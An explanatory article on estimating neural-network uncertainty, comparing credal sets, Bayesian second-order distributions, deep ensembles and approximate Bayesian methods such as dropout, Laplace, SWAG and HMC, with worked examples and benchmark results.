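# Credal sets and ensembles as measures of what a neural network does not know

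## What it means for a trained model to be unsure

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a user should rely on each prediction of a trained model. The need is clearest with neural networks. A network trained on photographs of roads will return an answer for a photograph of a kitchen, possibly with high probability. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model that is 95% confident in the wrong class offers false assurance and may go unquestioned, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models, or draw several versions of one model, and compare their predictions. The predictions are meant to differ when an input is unlike anything in the training data. The central question about this approach is whether they do so reliably.

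### From an input to class probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, the layers first turn the input, say the pixels of a camera frame, into one real number per class, which practitioners call a score or logit. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

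p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the score of class k, and K is the number of classes. With two classes, "obstacle" and "clear", and scores of 2 and 0, the probability of an obstacle is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. The formula always gives positive outputs that add up to one, whether the input is a good view of the road or a frame of pure static.

Training usually sets the scores by minimizing the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, averaged over the labelled examples. This pulls the outputs towards the frequencies of the labels. Suppose the training set holds many nearly identical frames and 30% of them are labelled "obstacle". If the network outputs a probability p of "obstacle" for all of them, their average loss is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.3. Where examples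 are dense, the data therefore largely determine the output, which estimates how often frames like these contain an obstacle.

The training loss has no term for regions without examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a very flexible model can draw almost any boundary through an empty region, so a point there could as easily fall in one class as the other. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs an extreme case in which all the training inputs are at one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit decides the label at another place. Even a billion training examples carry no information about that bit, though a single example from the second place would reveal it. A network trained on such data would still output some number for the second place, based on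 its architecture, random starting weights and training procedure.

A network can also be confidently wrong about ordinary inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that the network EfficientNet misclassified. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83.14% and the other "stone wall" with a probability of 87.63%.

A single list of class probabilities does not show how much evidence supports it. A 0.5 based on ten thousand frames is identical to a 0.5 from a region with no data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, write that a single softmax output treats the relation between inputs and outcomes as precisely known, so it can express only the randomness of the outcome. Human forecasts have the same limitation. One forecaster may be very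 sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another may offer 20% as a best guess from hardly any data.

### Chance and ignorance

A single probability does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty, called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the true probabilities of the outcomes were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are, and it comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a toss, nobody can do better than give probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find the answer in a dictionary. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives a useful test: anyone who knew exactly how probable each class is for a given input would have no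 epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if several classes remained possible.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can depend on what the model gets to see. Two classes that overlap when the model sees only brightness may separate cleanly once a depth sensor is added, so uncertainty that had counted as pure chance turns out to be removable. Researchers also dispute the distinction itself. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find its use in machine learning incoherent, and Young proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual measure of it.

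### Three inputs

A hypothetical vehicle has a camera and three neural networks, trained separately on the same labelled frames from different random starting points. Such a group of networks is called a deep ensemble, and each network is a member. For every frame, each member outputs a probability that an obstacle is ahead.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
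| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On input A, the members all predict a probability of about one half. Perhaps fog hides the road, and about half of the similar frames in training had something behind the fog. On input B, the average is the same, but the three predictions differ, so at most one of them can equal the true probability. This difference between the members' predictions for one input is called disagreement, and it is evidence that the training data did not determine the answer.

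The ensemble members all predict that input C is safe, but it contains an obstacle of a kind absent from the training frames. C is an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input, meaning that it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Because the members all make the same error, comparing their predictions cannot reveal it.

### A distribution over probabilities, or a set of them

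To keep A and B apart, an engineer has to store more than the average. There are two established ways to do it.

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all the models under consideration, and reweights each model by how probable it makes the training data to get the posterior. For a given frame, each model gives some probability of an obstacle, so a distribution over models produces a distribution over that probability, called a second-order distribution. An ensemble provides a crude version in which, as Wang and colleagues describe, practitioners give every member equal weight. This puts a third of the weight on each of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 for input B, and all of it on 0.50 for input A.

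Bayesian prediction averages over the possible models, which hides ignorance about which one is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin. If every bias α between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of heads is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. If the coin is certainly fair, the probability of heads is also 1/2. To tell the two cases apart, one must look at the second-order distribution, here the distribution over α, before taking the mean.

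A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as plausible, without weights or ranking. It is usually convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it contains every mixture of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee in which each person has one precise opinion but the committee as a whole has none. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The simplest of several ways to construct the set uses the lowest and highest probabilities given by the ensemble members as these bounds. On input B, the lower probability of an obstacle is then 0.05 and the upper is 0.95. On A both are 0.50, and on C both are 0.01. These values also determine the bounds for a clear road, since the upper probability of an event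 is one minus the lower probability of its opposite.

Each format loses some information. Suppose ninety-nine members out of a hundred output 0.05 and the last one outputs 0.95. The interval is as wide as on input B, while a second-order distribution with equal weights would give the odd member a weight of only 0.01. Whether this is sensible or falsely precise depends on whether the weights mean anything, and philosophers disagreed about that long before neural networks were in wide use.

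### Levi, Walley and the case for sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi was an early champion of credal sets, first in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and then in the book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Levi wrote in 1985 that rational agents often do not and should not regard exactly one probability function as permissible for working out expected utilities. For Levi, an agent may know its own state of mind perfectly well and still judge that any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, a phrase of his quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

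Levi also wanted the sets to be convex. He held that an agent undecided between two probability functions should not rule out any compromise in advance, and he took the possible compromises to be the weighted averages of the two. According to the encyclopedia's supplement, that step is thinly argued. Averaging can also destroy independence that both functions agree on. Suppose one function gives events X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and X and Y are independent under both. The equal mixture gives each event a probability of 1/2, but gives both together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

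The statistician Peter Walley turned the idea into a full theory of inference in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He later posed a puzzle that Bernard (2006) uses as an opening example in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. Someone holds a closed bag of coloured marbles and asks for the probability of drawing a red one. A person who spreads belief evenly over "red" and "not red" will answer 1/2, while one who spreads it evenly over red, blue and green will answer 1/3. Both know the same things about the bag, so their answers differ only because they listed the colours differently. Walley's model starts with a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, and the gap narrows as marbles are drawn.

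A uniform distribution also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 centimetres. A uniform distribution over the side gives about a 65% chance that the volume is below 4.5 cubic centimetres, the midpoint of the possible range from 1 to 8. A uniform distribution over the volume gives 50%. The two distributions disagree even though both are meant to represent the same lack of knowledge. The set of all distributions on the range avoids this problem because it is the same set whether we measure the cube by side or by volume.

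The statistician Ronald Fisher remarked that not knowing the chances of several outcomes and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge". A uniform distribution over heads and tails describes a coin that someone has tossed a thousand times and found fair. Defenders of credal sets represent the probability of heads as the single value 0.5 for that coin and as the whole interval from 0 to 1 for an untested coin.

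### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians answer that they can tell the coins apart by asking how much each probability would change after another toss. With a uniform prior over the bias, one head raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 for a coin never tossed before, but only to about 0.505 for a coin whose first hundred tosses split evenly. Philosophers call this resistance to change resilience, and it can be computed from the second-order distribution. Fisher's remark is therefore an objection to reporting the average alone, and a much weaker objection to Bayesian models as such. The cube example is harder to answer, because a uniform prior over a coin's bias also depends on the scale chosen for the bias.

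A more practical reply is that if the vehicle must either brake or drive on now, its expected loss under each action depends only on the average probability of an obstacle, so inputs A and B call for the same action. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that this argument no longer holds once the system may also refuse to answer, wait, or gather more information. A second look or new training data might resolve the uncertainty on B, but if the 0.50 on A is right, more of the same data would change nothing.

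Bayesians also object to credal sets themselves. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the credal set for heads runs from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value can be anywhere from −10 to 15, so refusing each one seems permissible, even though taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga concluded that rational probabilities must be sharp. Critics replied that some decision rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded this in an erratum.

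A second difficulty is that if the set of probabilities for a hypothesis spans everything from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence cannot narrow it. Bayes' rule leaves priors of 0 and 1 unchanged, and updating the priors in between still yields every value between 0 and 1. Walley accepted this and recommended sets a little short of total ignorance. The marble model can learn because, although it places no limits on the probabilities for the first draw, it excludes the opinions about the bag's contents that are most resistant to evidence.

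A wide interval also doesn't always mean there is little evidence. If one reliable witness testifies that a coin favours heads and another that it favours tails, the interval is wide despite plenty of testimony. For a neural network, the choice between the two formats matters less than this debate suggests. Both distinguish A from B but give no warning about C, because both are computed from the same three outputs.

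### The order of the work

In practice, the work has two steps. The first, building, is to train or sample the members and turn their outputs into a second-order distribution or a credal set. The second, measuring, is to reduce that object to one number per input, such as the gap between the highest and lowest output, which is 0.90 on B and zero on both A and C. Gillis and Trappenberg keep the two steps separate because most measures work with any method that yields a collection of predictions, so a poor result may come from either step.

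The uncertainty estimate must then be tested indirectly, because no data set records the true amount of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers check whether the estimate is higher on inputs that the model gets wrong or on inputs from outside the training distribution. It makes sense to set the level at which the system abstains, calls a person or takes the more cautious action only after this test. A rule that stops the vehicle whenever the gap exceeds 0.30 will stop it for input B but not for input C. Any threshold low enough to stop it for C would also stop it on every frame where the members agree.

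## Training a deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed ensembles like the one in the vehicle example as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which were harder to implement and slower to train. Training an ensemble requires almost no code beyond what is needed to train one network.

### The procedure

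1. Choose an architecture that outputs a probability distribution, such as a softmax classifier, and use it for every member.
2. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule (explained below).
3. Give each member its own random starting weights.
4. Train each member separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples into a different order each time.
5. For a new input, average the members' probabilities with equal weights.

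With M members, the last step is p(y|x) = (p_1(y|x) + … + p_M(y|x)) / M. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended M = 5.

A scoring rule measures how well a probability forecast matches what happened. It is proper if only the true probabilities give the best expected score. The log-loss is proper, which is why it was smallest at 0.3 when 30% of the frames contained an obstacle. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, summed over the classes, is also proper. The absolute difference is not, because on the same frames it would be smallest at a forecast of zero. A network trained on it would therefore learn to make overconfident forecasts.

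The original method also included adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples altered slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It helped on some data sets but not others, and the paper lists it as optional.

Older ensembles, such as random forests of decision trees, often use bagging, which trains each member on a different sample of the data, drawn with replacement. The chance that N draws from N examples all miss a particular one is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and shuffled training data made the members varied enough without it.

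They also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added members, the average prediction for letters spread more evenly over the ten digits, as it should. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Predicting a number

When the target is a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, each member outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The training loss for a true value y is, up to a constant,

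½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the first term. The loss is therefore lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error.

The ensemble's mean is the average of the members' means. Its variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose three members predict mean distances to an obstacle of 17, 20 and 23 metres, with variances of 1, 2 and 3. The ensemble's mean is 20 metres. The average variance is 2, and the variance of the means is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The ensemble's variance is therefore 8, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 metres.

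The 2 is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and the 6 as epistemic, but the 2 may not come from randomness in the data. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate simulations of airflow and car crashes, in which the same input always gives the same result. One of their models, based on a Gaussian process, also learned this kind of variance. They interpret it as error the model could not remove, since the data had no randomness.

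A common shortcut is to train the members on squared error alone and report only the variance of the means, which would be 6 in the example. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked less well than their full method on a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. They also compared the full method with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with one network while randomly switching off some of its units. On a benchmark data set called Energy, the full method had a lower log-loss (1.38 against 1.99) but a larger typical error (2.09 against 1.66). They suggest that the error was larger because their loss rewards good variances as well as accurate means.

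### Why separate starts give different networks

All members minimize the same loss on the same data. If that loss had a single lowest point, as it does for many simpler models, they would all reach it and make the same prediction for every input.

Researchers picture a neural network's loss as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. The landscape has many low places, but networks that reach different ones can still make the same predictions, because some changes to the weights, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections, leave the output unchanged.

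Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks' predictions as well as their weights. They trained image classifiers from several random sets of starting weights, saved versions of each network during training, and sampled new networks with weights close to those of each finished network. Versions from a single run could have quite different weights but still made similar predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights made clearly different predictions.

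The gap was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured how far the predictions were from their average, with zero meaning identical predictions. The result was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for versions from one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three ways of sampling around a finished network.

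The loss rises along a straight line from one member's solution to another's, but earlier work had found curved paths of low loss between every pair of solutions tested. Fort and colleagues confirmed that accuracy stays nearly constant along such a path while the predictions change. Although this result is often described as members lying in separate valleys, a better picture may be one long, winding valley with different functions at different points along its floor.

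Random starting weights and random data order both make the members differ, but the starting weights matter more. The members are still not fully independent. Suppose two classifiers with ten classes are each right on 90% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19% of images: 18% where exactly one is right, and just under 1% where both are wrong in different ways. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that separately trained networks disagree less often than that, so their errors are partly correlated.

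### The 2019 benchmark

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, they compared deep ensembles with other methods on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity each, and also tested the methods on text, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA. Their ensembles had ten members.

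One of their measures was the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar stated confidence. The table gives the median over the distorted test sets and, after the slash, the 75th percentile, which reflects harder conditions. Temperature scaling is a correction that divides a network's scores by a constant fitted on separate data.

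| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and dropout were about equal at the median, and the ensemble did better under heavier distortion. But an approximate Bayesian method did best on handwritten digits, and dropout overtook the ensemble on advertising data once Ovadia and colleagues had scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries.

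Every method became less reliable as the shift grew. In the DNA test, the classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria, then tested on sequences from those ten and sixty others. Even for the best method, a deep ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

These results are about the averaged prediction. They do not show that disagreement between the members caused the improvement, which is a separate and more doubtful claim.

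Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but cite a 2021 finding by Rahaman and Thiery that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. In the engineering comparison by Tangsali and colleagues, the ranking of ensembles, dropout and a Gaussian-process method depended on the data set and the measure used.

### Can one larger network do the same?

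Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argued that a single, larger network can provide the same benefits. They began by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a forecast with class probabilities p_k, let U = 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²), which is zero when one class has all the probability. Then

U of the average = variance among members + average U of the members

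In the vehicle example, the members gave probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 for input B. The total uncertainty is 0.50, of which 0.27 comes from disagreement between the members and 0.23 is the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. For input A, all three members gave 0.50, so the disagreement is 0 and the total of 0.50 comes entirely from the uncertainty of the individual predictions.

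Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones when the individual members are equally unsure about both. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but the difference almost disappeared when they compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, U. Disagreement had risen because each member was less sure, which a single network's output would also have shown.

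An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network both reached a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. Across many architectures, an ensemble performed about as well on shifted data as one would predict for a single network that did equally well on ordinary data.

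Ovadia and colleagues had earlier doubled the number of filters in their single networks to see whether size explained the ensemble's results, and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. This does not contradict Abe and colleagues' finding, because they deliberately chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance. Ovadia and colleagues showed that simply widening a network may not produce such a match. Abe and colleagues accept that a matching network is not always easy to train, and still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a model.

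Their test of disagreement is also limited to shifted images from classes that the networks had learned, so it does not cover an object of an entirely new kind, such as the obstacle in input C. The house-number experiment does use new classes, but Fort and colleagues did not check how much of the disagreement merely reflected the members' individual uncertainty. Still, anyone who claims that disagreement gives a warning that one network cannot give now has to test that claim at equal levels of individual uncertainty.

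### What extra members buy and cost

For any input, the Brier score of the averaged forecast is lower than the members' average Brier score by exactly the variance among their forecasts. If input B contains an obstacle, the three members score 1.805, 0.500 and 0.005, an average of 0.77. The averaged forecast scores 0.50, and the difference is the 0.27 found above. On input C, where the members agree, averaging does not improve the score.

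The same identity explains why small ensembles do so well. If the members differ only through independent random choices, the expected gain from M of them is 1 − 1/M of the gain from an unlimited number. Two members provide half of it, five provide 80% and ten provide 90%. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fit this closely. The Brier score, in thousandths, fell from 0.317 with one network to 0.280 with five and 0.275 with ten. The error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% and 18.7%. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members and found most of the benefit in the first five.

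An ensemble of five networks requires about five times the computation of one network, both in training and in use, and five times the storage. Tangsali and colleagues note that running the members in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total computation. They add that a variance estimated from a few members is unstable. An ensemble large enough to give a good average may therefore be too small to measure precisely how much its members disagree on a single input.

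### Cheaper members

Several methods cut the cost by letting members share weights or training.

| Method | Shared | Different for each member |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | One full set of weights | Two short vectors per layer that rescale the weights |
| Masksembles | One full set of weights | A fixed mask that switches off some units |
| Packed ensemble | One network's size and a single pass through it | A separate, narrower subnetwork |
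| Sub-ensemble | The early layers | The later layers |
| Snapshot ensemble | One training run | The moment at which training saved the weights |

In BatchEnsemble, member m multiplies each entry W_ij of a shared weight matrix by r_i × s_j, where r and s are that member's own vectors. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, each new member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. But Gillis and Trappenberg report that Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found that the members made nearly identical predictions and were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The shared weights receive the same training signal from every member, and the small individual adjustments cannot outweigh it.

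Masksembles lie between Monte Carlo dropout and a full ensemble. Dropout switches off a different set of units at every prediction, whereas Masksembles use the same few masks throughout. The more the masks overlap, the more weights the members share.

Packed ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues introduced in 2022, divide a network's channels into groups that do not exchange signals. The members share no weights, which avoids BatchEnsemble's problem, but each member has less capacity than a full network.

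Snapshot ensembling trains one network while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and saves a copy at the end of each cycle. This takes only one training run, but Fort and colleagues' results suggest that the copies will be more alike than networks trained from separate starts. Fine-tuning several members from one pretrained network may also make them more alike.

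### Varying the data as well

Some practitioners already have ensembles from a different procedure, five-fold cross-validation. A developer divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, leaving out a different part each time to test that network. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, does this by default and averages the five networks' predictions for new patients. Practitioners may also want to use the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

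In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 studies that used ensembles in this field and found that seven described cross-validation networks as a deep ensemble. The difference matters because each cross-validation network is trained without a different fifth of the data. If a rare condition appears mostly in one fifth, the network trained without that fifth may disagree with the others about it, even though the full data set contains enough examples.

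Kirscher and colleagues then trained true deep ensembles and cross-validation ensembles on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Both produced about equally accurate outlines. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three, with calibration errors of 0.167, 0.183 and 0.179, compared with 0.193, 0.196 and 0.199 for the cross-validation ensembles. They also seemed slightly better at identifying failed cases, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. On the CT and retina images, the uncertainty of the cross-validation ensembles corresponded a little better to where experts had drawn different outlines.

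The comparison mixes the effect of varying the data with the effect of training on less of it, because each member of the deep ensemble had a quarter more training examples. Training five networks with different initial weights on the same 80% of the data would have separated the two effects.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more general account of what an ensemble's spread estimates. They take a frequentist view, asking how much a prediction would change if someone repeated the whole process of collecting data and training a network. That variation has two sources. In terms of variance,

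total = average variance across random starts + variance across data sets

where the second term first averages over the random starts for each data set. A deep ensemble has only one data set, so it estimates the first term and omits the second.

To compare the two, Jain and Bates imitated new data sets by giving random weights to the existing examples, and trained a full ensemble on each version. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on each of ten versions. They used a measure based on entropy, but split it in the same way. The part due to the data was smaller than the part due to random training: about 0.21 times as large on CIFAR-10, 0.50 on ImageNet, 0.55 on a small set of skin images and 0.42 on news articles. The uncertainty measured by an ordinary deep ensemble was 83% to 94% as large as the random-training part, and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order.

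This helps explain why deep ensembles work even though they ignore variation in the data. On these four tasks, they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. Jain and Bates also prove that, with enough data, their combined estimate approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proof assumes that some setting of the network gives the true probabilities and that the data could identify that setting. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Adding the missing term would not help with input C either, because reweighting the vehicle's training frames cannot produce a kind of obstacle that none of them contains.

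## Approximating Bayesian inference in a neural network

In a deep ensemble, every trained network counts equally. Bayesian inference gives a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights. If w is the full list of weights and D is the training data, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior is p(w), and p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. The left side is the posterior. The prediction for a new input x averages over all possible networks:

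p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For some simple models, such as a straight line with Gaussian noise, both expressions have exact formulas. A neural network's nonlinear layers rule this out. Computing the integral numerically is also infeasible, because trying only ten values for each of 100 weights would mean evaluating 10^100 networks, and modern networks have millions of weights or more.

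Finding one peak of the posterior is much easier, because ordinary training already does it. The negative log posterior is, up to a constant, the total log-loss plus a term from the prior. With a Gaussian prior, that term is the "weight decay" penalty on large weights. The peak that training finds is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. It is a single network, so there is no disagreement between networks to measure. The methods below are all meant to recover some of the variety that the MAP solution leaves out.

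### Four approximations

**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to fit. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a widely used version called Bayes by Backprop. It usually gives each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation, and treats the weights as independent. Training minimizes

−E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

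The first term is the average log-loss of networks drawn from q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this divergence acts partly as weight decay on the means (*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2017). The method doubles the number of trainable parameters, and each prediction needs several sampled networks.

Treating the weights as independent can greatly understate uncertainty. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, because the training data determine their sum much more precisely than their difference. The true variance is 0.2 for the sum and 3.8 for the difference. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so the sum and the difference both have a variance of 0.38. If familiar inputs depend on the sum and an unfamiliar one depends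 on the difference, the approximation understates the variance on the unfamiliar input by a factor of ten.

**Monte Carlo dropout** needs no new training method if the network already uses dropout. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training is equivalent to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a distribution directly over functions. The approximating distribution q is the distribution of networks obtained by switching units off at random. Prediction uses repeated passes through the network, which can run in parallel.

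The spread of a model's outputs across dropout passes depends partly on the chosen dropout rate. Suppose a model has one weight, m, and keeps its only unit with probability 0.9. If it is trained on noiseless data where y = x, the squared loss is smallest at m = 1, however many examples there are. At x = 1, the model then outputs 1 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.09 that more data won't reduce. Later versions of the method learn the dropout rate to address this.

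The architecture also affects the spread of a network's predictions. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa and tested them far beyond the range of the data. All the networks predicted implausible values there. A network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) had a wide spread. A network with tanh units had a spread so much narrower that they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

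**The Laplace approximation** starts from a network that someone has already trained. It fits a Gaussian around the MAP weights:

p(w | D) ≈ N(w_MAP, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the regularized loss at those weights. Where the loss curves steeply, small changes to the weights make the fit much worse, so the Gaussian is narrow. For a million weights H has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, recommend applying the method only to the last layer by default. This adds almost no computation to that of the original network, and in their tests it usually worked better than applying the method to all the weights after training.

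Daxberger and colleagues tested this default on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images from other data sets. It lowered average confidence on those images from 76.1% to 69.0%, but the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%. A deep ensemble reached 94.0%. Lowering confidence helps detection only if confidence falls more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Also, if the fixed early layers turn the unknown obstacle in input C into the same features as a clear road, every sampled last layer will treat it as a clear road.

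*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced **SWAG**, which also fits a Gaussian but gets its shape from the path of the weights during training. It continues training a finished network with a high, constant learning rate and uses the average position of the weights as the Gaussian's mean. The covariance combines each weight's variance with the last K deviations from the running average, which record how weights moved together. SWAG therefore stores K + 2 extra numbers for each weight. Earlier theory had linked this kind of movement to the posterior, but Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions fail for deep networks. They instead supported SWAG with measurements showing that the Gaussian matched the shape of the posterior around a solution.

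| Method | What it assumes about the posterior | Extra work in training | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Usually an independent Gaussian for each weight | Twice the parameters and a new loss | One pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Fixed weights with units randomly off | None if dropout is already in use | One pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | A Gaussian around one solution, last layer only | One curvature calculation | About one pass |
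| SWAG | A Gaussian around the average of late weights | Further training and stored weights | One pass per sample |

Daxberger and colleagues found that SWAG took almost twice as long to train as a single network and, with the recommended 30 samples, more than ten times as long to make predictions. Apart from dropout, these approximations describe the region around one solution. Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled around one solution make more similar predictions than networks trained from separate starting points.

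### A very expensive reference

A method can do well on benchmarks without approximating the posterior well. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to produce a reference against which approximations can be compared. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on the loss surface, gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for errors in the steps. With enough repetitions, the accepted points become samples from the posterior.

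Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialized processors for a small image classifier, ResNet-20. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using all 40,960 training images. After discarding the early samples, they kept 240 from each of three independent runs. In total, the runs made more than 60 million passes through the training data.

They then compared methods that need less computation with this reference. Agreement in the table is the share of ordinary test images for which a method and the reference predicted the same class. The HMC figure compares one run with the other two. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics is a sampler that needs less computation and works by adding noise to ordinary training steps.

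| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble (50 members) | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

The deep ensemble was closer to the reference than variational inference was, although only variational inference is meant to approximate the posterior. The reference may itself be wrong, because no test can prove that such a sampler has found all the important regions of the posterior. The three runs still differed in some of their weights, though their predictions were much more consistent.

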